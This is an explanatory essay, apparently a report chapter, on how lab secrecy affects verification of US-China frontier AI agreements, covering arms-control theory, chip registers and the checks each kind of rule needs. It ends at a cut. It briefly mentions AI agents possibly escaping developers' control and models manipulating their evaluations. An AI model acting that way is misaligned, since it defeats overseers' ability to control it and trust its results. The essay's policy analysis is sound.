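# Does Secrecy at AI Labs Help or Hinder the Verification of International AI Agreements?

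## What do AI labs keep secret, and what would an agreement need to check?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. To train a model, a lab uses computers to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training tasks. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work. Engineers call the processing power used "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

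Some of the dangers of such models would cross borders. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, mention easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. They think risks this large could lead even rival powers to cooperate, as happened in nuclear arms control. But a state may refuse to limit itself if it cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes this problem for both countries. If American labs slow down while China continues at full speed, Washington may give up a strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers while believing that American labs are secretly advancing, it has every reason to break the agreement.

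An agreement to limit frontier AI would therefore probably need verification, meaning checks, either agreed or unilateral, that each party is following the rules. Labs and governments now keep secret much of the information that verifiers would want to see. How much this secrecy undermines the checks depends on what is kept secret and from whom.

### Security, secrecy and sabotage

Security means the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from stealing or altering a lab's models, code or data. Examples include encrypting model weights and requiring a second person's approval before any employee can copy them.

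Secrecy means withholding information about what a lab has, does or plans, whether or not anyone could steal it. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of training compute and how OpenAI put together the training data. The company gave competition and safety as its reasons.

Protection from sabotage keeps a training run or data centre working when somebody tries to break it. An attacker who disables a data centre's cooling stops the training run without taking any files or learning any secrets. Sabotage protection overlaps with security, since an intruder who corrupts the training code both alters the lab's property and sabotages its work. But the two need different defences, since encryption, for example, does not protect a cooling plant.

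A lab can secure its model weights without keeping its activities secret, and vice versa. It could announce the date, size and purpose of every training run while keeping the weights well protected, or it could say nothing about a run whose weights any competent hacker could copy. This matters for an agreement because a rival state needs certain facts about what the lab is doing but does not need a copy of the model.

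*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, sets out the five-level scale usually used to measure a lab's security. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a lab could probably stop from stealing its weights. A lab at Security Level 1 (SL1) should be able to stop amateurs, and one at SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, SL4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and SL5 those same states when the theft is a top priority. The scale measures protection against the theft of weights, not how much a lab tells the public or how well its power supply would survive an attack.

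### What there is to hide

The weights are the most obvious thing to steal, because whoever copies them has the model. A rival lab or state would avoid the cost of training, though it would still need chips to run the model. Criminals could train the model to stop refusing to help with attacks. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Labs that publish their weights may still keep all their other secrets.

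Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, such as a better way to order the stages of training or to reward a model for correct reasoning. Rival labs would gain most from them because they already have the chips and staff to use them. A researcher can memorise many such methods and take them to the next job, so securing the servers gives only limited protection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that methods may improve fast enough to drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do. If they are right, a leaked method could be worth as much to a rival as a large shipment of chips.

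A lab's training data interests competitors, who could copy the mixture. It also interests people who don't want to copy the technology, such as authors and publishers who suspect that the lab used their work without permission. A saboteur might want to know the sources in order to plant misleading material in them.

Customer data differs from a lab's own secrets because it belongs to somebody else. Businesses and officials put contracts, source code and medical questions into AI systems, and foreign intelligence services and the customers' competitors would like to read them. The lab owes its customers confidentiality whether or not it benefits from keeping their data secret. An inspector who examined everything on a cluster of chips to look for a forbidden training run could see this data.

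Computing capacity covers how many chips a lab has, where they are and what they are used for. Competitors could use the figures to guess when the next model will arrive, and a hostile military could use the locations to choose targets. This secret is also the hardest to keep completely, because large data centres need power lines and buildings, which satellites can photograph. Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to learn the broad shape of each other's investments in compute and power without anyone's cooperation. They do not expect states to gain reliable, detailed knowledge of the computations themselves this way.

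Military and intelligence uses of AI are government secrets more than lab secrets. An adversary that knew which models an army relied on, and for what, could look for their weaknesses. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that future treaties might have to cover it.

A party may also want to hide a breach. A covert project, meaning AI development concealed from the other parties in violation of an agreement, has to keep its chips, staff and plans secret. An honest lab that merely wants to stay ahead of its competitors has to do the same, so the two look much alike from outside. More openness would help to distinguish them, but governments believe that the transparency needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

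### Prover and verifier

In the literature on verification, the prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Under an agreement between equals, each state plays both roles. Some checks, such as satellite photography and espionage, are unilateral, and the prover need not know of them. In cooperative verification, the prover helps, for instance by opening a site or handing over records. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

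For AI, Baker and colleagues break the verifier's job down into subgoals, which come to three tasks.

The verifier must first establish that declarations are accurate. A declaration is the prover's report of which model it trained, with what code and data, on how many chips, and for how long. The verifier needs evidence that the model and its outputs were produced that way. Otherwise, a lab might declare a small training run and show a small model when its chips had produced a much larger one.

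The verifier must also establish that the declared work obeys the rules, since a truthful declaration can describe a forbidden act. Sometimes this means comparing a number with a limit. In other cases the verifier must have the model tested. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring every future frontier model to be tested for how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer could not deploy the model at large scale until further tests showed that the developer had dealt with the problem.

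Finally, the verifier must establish that nothing significant is undeclared, whether in data centres it knows about or in any it does not. This is called completeness. For a known data centre, the work resembles an audit. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them at an average of 40 per cent of that rate. In 90 days they perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the lab declares a training run of 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for that period, the verifier will want to know how the lab used the other two-thirds. It may have used them to serve customers, or for a second training run that it did not declare.

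Hidden sites are a harder problem because the prover has to show that none exist, and no number of visits to declared sites can show that. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a verifier would have to worry about small data centres as well as large ones.

The word "significant" makes the requirement easier to meet. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, which excludes universities and small firms. Not every violation has to be detected directly, either. A prover that is breaking the rules may refuse to cooperate, and an agreement can treat that refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation may presume the worst from such a refusal.

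Success in all three tasks would not guarantee that a model is safe. A verifier might confirm beyond doubt that a lab trained a model with fewer operations than the limit, and the model might still be dangerous because the rule's writers chose the wrong limit. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate and largely unsolved problem.

### Four kinds of agreement

Most proposals for limiting frontier AI come down to one of four kinds of rule, or to a mixture of them:

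- **Advance notice:** each party tells the others before it begins a training run above an agreed size.
- **Compute limit:** no party uses more than an agreed number of operations to train a model.
- **Pause:** all parties stop developing more capable models, for a fixed time or until they meet agreed conditions.
- **Rules on models:** parties may train or deploy only those models that satisfy agreed requirements, such as passing a safety test.

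Wagman's own proposal is a conditional pause, in which the parties would agree on warning signs in advance and slow or stop specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. The suggested signs include fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of compute. Only the jump in compute has much chance of being visible from outside the lab. A government would have to learn of the others from the lab, an evaluator inside it, or a spy. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that the parties do better by complying.

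### Where diplomacy stands

At the end of 2026, the United States and China have a forum for discussing AI and a plan for warning each other of accidents, but no agreement that limits frontier AI.

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement. The visit did produce a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the one-page Chinese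 statement as light on details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would require a message or what each side would then tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November neither government had publicly named who would staff the channel.

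Such a channel could calm a crisis, but it verifies nothing. The receiving side learns only what the sender chooses to report.

American officials have also set limits on where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more modest aims for the next round. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

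Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would be a difficult commitment to start verifying, because Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious effort. Competition continued in the week of the summit, when the US Commerce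 Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government has announced any arrangement for verifying limits on frontier AI, and researchers are still doing the groundwork. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western authors on the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing, and engagement with the authorities and companies concerned. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if they adopted them today, but probably could after about five years of serious work. Baker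 and colleagues count six largely independent sources of evidence, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. Those programmes could start with relatively little preparation, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

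## Why can proof of compliance give away secrets?

An inspector who checks a data centre for a forbidden training run will probably also learn other things, such as how many of the chips are working, how the engineers have connected them, and whether the army is a customer. A state might therefore refuse even a check that worked perfectly. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons.

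The political scientists Coe and Vaynman conclude that rivals fail to agree on arms limits because inspections dangerously reveal more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would do better to settle on the outcome a race would produce and keep the money. People usually explain the lack of such agreements by the fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to check for itself. Coe and Vaynman therefore attribute the problem to the access itself.

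Harack and colleagues describe this trade-off between transparency and security for AI. "Security" here means a state's safety from attack or from defeat in an arms race, not the protection of files against theft. Even a lab that is safe from hackers might reveal secrets to inspectors.

### When is a deal possible?

Coe and Vaynman mathematically modeled two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In simplified form, the model sets a minimum and a maximum level of access.

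Let *t* be the chance that the verifier detects cheating, which rises as the prover grants more access. The prover will keep the agreement only if

*t* × *S* ≥ *T*

where *T* is what the prover could expect to gain from secret cheating and *S* is what it would lose if caught. *S* cannot be larger than the amount the two states save by avoiding an arms race, because the verifier would not pay more than that to keep the agreement alive. The smallest *t* that meets this condition is the floor.

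The ceiling depends on what the verifier could do with the information. Let *X*(*t*) be what the verifier could get for itself by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned, in an attack or an arms race. Let *R* be what the prover could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and let *V* be the total value that the two states share while the agreement lasts. Both will keep it only if

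*X*(*t*) + *R* ≤ *V*

Otherwise there is not enough value to give each state as much as it could get by breaking the deal. *X*(*t*) rises with access, so the largest *t* that meets this condition is the ceiling. A deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. (The full model also discounts future gains and allows for cheating that succeeds before anyone detects it.)

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 100 and that an arms race would leave the verifier with 45 and the prover with 25, wasting the other 30. Suppose also that the prover loses whatever the verifier gains from inside information. *S* is then at most 30. If secret cheating is worth 15 to the prover, the chance of detection must be at least 15/30, or 50 per cent. If the prover could get 40 by arming openly, the agreement holds only while *X*(*t*) is 60 or less.

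If the inspections reveal little except compliance, *X*(*t*) might be 45 + 20*t*. It reaches 60 when *t*, the chance of detection, is 75 per cent, so any access that gives a chance between 50 and 75 per cent will support a deal. But if the inspected site also holds military secrets, *X*(*t*) might be 45 + 50*t*, which reaches 60 when *t* is only 30 per cent. The verifier still needs 50 per cent, so there is no deal, even though one would save the two states 30 between them.

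The ceiling exists because the verifier is tempted to exploit what it sees and cannot credibly promise not to. A prover that fully intends to comply may therefore refuse access. If inspections revealed only whether the prover was complying, *X* would stay at 45 and the ceiling would disappear. Coe and Vaynman prove that in this case some level of access always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat. That result is the best argument for developing chips and procedures that can confirm compliance while disclosing little else.

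A verifier can misunderstand a refusal to allow inspection, as happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

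Nuclear inspectors may presume the worst from every refusal. If inspectors under an AI agreement did the same, they could condemn an honest lab that had closed a building to them because an intelligence agency was using it.

### The test-ban dispute of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven, as the Canadian AI professor Mark Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

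Soviet negotiators believed that compulsory inspections would serve as cover for espionage, and American officials understood the worry. A top-secret 1963 paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, observed that access to Soviet territory might reveal additional targets and improve an American strike on Soviet forces. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

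The gap between three and seven was one obstacle, but the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology.

A nuclear tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and both sides of the American debate over a test ban could use this to support their case. Opponents could assume the conditions that made muffling easiest, while supporters could stress how hard it would be to do unnoticed. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects similar disputes over limits on compute. Even if engineers estimate how large an undeclared training run would escape detection, people can still disagree about how large a run a government should be willing to miss.

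### Where do data centres fit?

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and traced the difference to two properties.

One of the two properties is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the uses look alike, the verifier needs more access to have the same chance of detecting a violation. The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. In the model, wider use therefore makes *X*(*t*) rise faster.

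| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology: the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail |

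A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, but in the 1970s they agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in how the missiles were based. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so nobody could tell them apart in a photograph. By the early 1970s, only the missiles were in underground silos.

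Both changes probably helped, but they suggest different policies for AI. Governments could improve their instruments or make the activity they want to limit easier to recognise.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI itself in the dead zone. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that checking the most general AI models would probably mean disclosing algorithms and training data. Nuclear inspections were more acceptable because a visit to a power station reveals little about an army's tanks and aircraft. They suggest deliberately making military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

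Daley is somewhat more hopeful because he considers a narrower target, the computing used for training. He places large clusters of AI chips between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a frontier data centre is large and stays in one place. It also needs power, cooling and thousands of chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the work inside is more like biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. One cluster may serve a chatbot, a permitted experiment and an intelligence agency.

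The two assessments are compatible. An agreement on how armies use AI would fall in the dead zone, while verifiers of a limit on very large training runs could at least start with buildings that satellites can find. They would still need the prover's help to learn what the chips inside had been used for.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemistry and biology are both everyday industries with valuable trade secrets, but only the treaty on chemical weapons has an inspection system.

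The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows international inspectors into private chemical plants. The civilian chemical industry is widespread, and Vaynman and Volpe report that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Governments had similar worries about their own sites. In 1984 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all military or government-owned facilities, but according to Coe and Vaynman, the intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected. They did not want to open secret sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons, and they thought the United States should not propose terms it could not accept.

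The convention deals with these concerns through managed access, a set of rules for inspections that one state demands of another at short notice. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to a violation. These rules have been tested little in practice, because no state demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

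The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no standing inspection system. Negotiators worked on a protocol to add one from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet biological weapons programme Coe and Vaynman cite, write that the United States had already passed up a chance to inspect Russian laboratories in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. It did so even though it had recently discovered how large the Soviet programme was.

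Politics affected the negotiations over both chemical and biological weapons, but a technical compromise was easier to find for chemical weapons. A chemical test can show that a listed nerve agent is absent without revealing what else is in the sample. In biology, a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to keep the same organisms as a weapons laboratory, so finding them doesn't show what the laboratory is for. Inspectors would have to ask what the staff were doing and why, and competitors would want the same information.

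A compute limit resembles the chemical case in that the verifier can ask a narrow question, namely whether a particular training run exceeded the limit. The verifier could answer it using logs of chip use and network traffic, but those logs also contain information about how the lab trains its models.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better technology can make this problem worse, though it might also gradually solve it by letting verifiers learn more from less access.

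His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and hand over regular reports on chip use. A single report reveals little, but a year of reports might show how often a lab runs experiments and how reliable its chips are, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. AI makes this analysis easier. The rival could also store the reports and study them again with future tools, so a cautious prover has to assume that the rival will eventually extract any secrets they contain.

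Daley describes a feedback loop that starts with this fear. The prover hands over less data, which leaves the verifier less certain that the prover is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks. Those checks would reveal more, so the prover becomes even less willing to cooperate.

The argument is right about some improvements in monitoring but not all. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the effect of an improvement depends on how much other information comes with each gain in detection. In the earlier invented case, a deal was possible with *X*(*t*) at 45 + 20*t*. A tool that doubles what the verifier learns about both compliance and everything else changes nothing, because the prover can grant half the access for the same result. If the tool doubles only the other information, *X*(*t*) becomes 45 + 40*t* and the ceiling drops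 from 75 to 37.5 per cent. That is below the floor of 50, so no deal is possible. A tool that improves only detection raises the ceiling.

Satellites made more agreements possible because they could monitor a country from outside its territory. They also collected a lot of other military information, but a rival could collect it with or without a treaty, so signing one revealed nothing extra.

In the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own plants on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew that this arrangement would miss some violations,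 but accepted it because it detected enough at a much lower risk. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987.

Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls filterability. A filterable system separates the answer about compliance from all other information, both in its technology and in the institution that runs it. It also lets the prover check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. Before the parties adopted the system, testers would try to extract secrets by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. The parties would also limit how long anyone could keep the records.

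Nobody has shown that this can work for frontier AI. Daley says it is conjecture that compute monitoring could be filterable against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but a whole agreement would be much broader. Filterability also applies only to information the prover hands over, and no treaty procedure can stop an intelligence service from drawing conclusions from other sources. Daley expects filterability to slow the feedback loop but not end it.

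### What the leader has to lose

When two states inspect each other, the one with the better AI usually gives away more. An inspector from the lagging state might learn a training method that saves that state's labs months of work, while one from the leading state would see mostly methods that its own labs already know or have abandoned. The leader may also want the agreement less. Daley notes that a state that expects a large lead to become a lasting advantage has little reason to join even a scheme that only gives each side warning of the other's progress.

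How much the leader loses from inspection depends partly on what its rival already knows. Coe and Vaynman report that in 1951 the CIA tried to estimate which superpower would learn more from mutual inspections. It expected the United States to gain more of the general information that inspectors pick up along the way, because Soviet society was so closed. But it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, because Soviet intelligence in that field was limited. By the same reasoning, an AI lab whose methods had already leaked would lose less from inspection.

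A state may also refuse inspections because they would show that it is weaker than others think. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, and might have stopped believing in it if it had learned how low the stocks were. China might likewise not want to reveal how many advanced chips it has, if it has fewer than its rivals think.

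Labs already limit what they show outsiders in their own countries for fear of helping competitors. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not judge between them without seeing it. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

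The access was still useful. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

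Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year, when METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Two assessments are too few to establish a pattern, but Coe and Vaynman's argument predicts this difference, because a study of how fast a lab's research is moving comes closer to the secrets that competitors want.

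METR acted as a third-party monitor, which sees the secrets and publishes only its findings. Coe and Vaynman think such a monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off if both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq had good reason to doubt that its inspectors would do both. Anthropic was willing to show METR its evidence, but the Chinese government would have to take an American organisation's word for what that evidence contained.

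## How much would inspectors need to see under each kind of agreement?

How much secrecy hinders verification depends on the rule being verified. METR needed Anthropic's internal data because it was studying how fast the company's research was moving, but an inspector who only has to confirm that a data center is switched off doesn't need that data. The strictest rules therefore don't always require the most disclosure.

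*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres by what they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need special rules about hardware. Every kind of agreement depends on knowing where the chips are, and a verifier can start looking for them without anyone's permission.

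### What can a rival learn from outside?

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviews what outsiders could find at different scales. It concludes that satellite images reliably reveal undisguised sites with 10,000 or more H100s. It cites a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

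The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records, where a verifier can get them, are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips.

Sales records, building permits and company documents help fill the gap. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for and set a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.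 They say nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works to conceal it, although intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public sources suggest.

Whether this is good enough depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a stated size, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would reach the lowest of these limits in about a month and the highest in about 80 years. A verifier could therefore rely largely on finding big buildings if the limit were high, but would need help from the state it was checking if the limit were low.

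### What does limited cooperation add?

A register of chips would help most. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding existing undeclared ones, and making sure that known chips are used within the rules. They expect only the search for undeclared chips to become unmanageable as smaller clusters become dangerous. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was running its part of such a system honestly.

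Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread one training run over many sites. In the simplest version, inspectors visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings.

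A location check could replace some of these visits. The chip replies to messages from servers in known places, and the servers time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The verifier may learn only the chip's general location. But the method needs new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

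A register reveals how much a country has invested in AI and which sites a hostile military might target, but not model weights, training methods or customer data. What else inspectors must see depends on the rule they are checking.

### What evidence does each rule require?

#### A pause

A pause is simplest to verify when every AI chip is switched off. Inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks and monitor the power supply without seeing any code. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when other checks leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point.

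A shutdown would also stop every useful AI service, so most governments would prefer to stop the training of new models and keep existing ones running. Inspectors would then have to distinguish the two. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips, because chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answer is only a little text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones to anything outside. The group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but no access to the code.

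*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds other measures, such as regularly erasing the chips' memory and recomputing a sample of outputs to confirm that the chips were answering users. Recomputing an answer requires the model and the user's question, so this check risks exposing more of the lab's and its customers' secrets. According to the essay, no known prototype met the standards it proposed.

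#### Advance notice

A rule that requires only advance notice of training runs forbids much less than a pause, but it may expose more of a lab's secrets than a shutdown would. Competitors learn from each notice roughly when the lab's next model will arrive and how large it will be. The verifier also has to check that the lab has not started a run without giving notice, which requires much the same records of chip use as a compute limit would.

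#### A compute limit

Inspectors can ignore a site with too few chips to break the limit, provided it cannot combine them with chips at other sites. At larger sites, they need the lab's record of what its chips did so they can audit it for undeclared runs. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The record would reveal how often the lab runs experiments and how efficiently it uses its hardware. To check the entries, the verifier might re-run some of the declared jobs and compare the results, which requires the code and data for those jobs. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but they call such a facility "a tall order".

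#### Rules on models

A rule about what a model may do, or how a lab may train it, requires evidence about individual pieces of work. Negotiators first have to turn a general aim into checkable claims, a step that Shih and colleagues discuss for the United States and China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives as examples the claims that training is following agreed code and data, and that the model running on a set of chips has passed certain tests.

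Testing a model requires less access than examining its training, but the inspector still needs to know that the lab has supplied the right model and not a less dangerous version. Special hardware might let an inspector run agreed tests without seeing the weights, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a capable state. They add that the tests are not good enough to establish many of the properties governments would care about.

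AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a much more open arrangement. Inspectors would work beside the lab's staff, question them about their research and direct AI agents to search company data for violations. This would make a forbidden project much harder to hide, but the inspectors would also see nearly everything a competitor might want to know.

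| Rule | Evidence needed, besides a chip register | Secrets exposed, besides chip numbers and locations |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause, with all AI chips off** | Seals, cameras and power readings | Almost none |
| **Pause on training, with existing models in use** | Limits on connections between chips; perhaps recomputed outputs | How chips are arranged; perhaps models and samples of customer data |
| **Advance notice** | Date and size of each large run; records showing no undeclared run | Likely release dates; pace of research |
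| **Compute limit** | Usage records for every large cluster; re-running of selected jobs | Pace of research and efficiency; code and data for selected jobs |
| **Rules on models** | Tests of models; evidence about training code and data; perhaps staff interviews | Training methods and data; weaknesses of models; perhaps sensitive uses |

Negotiators can therefore preserve more secrecy if states give up some useful computing. A state that would refuse foreign access to its usage records might still agree to keep some of its chips switched off.

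### How would MIRI's draft agreement control chips?

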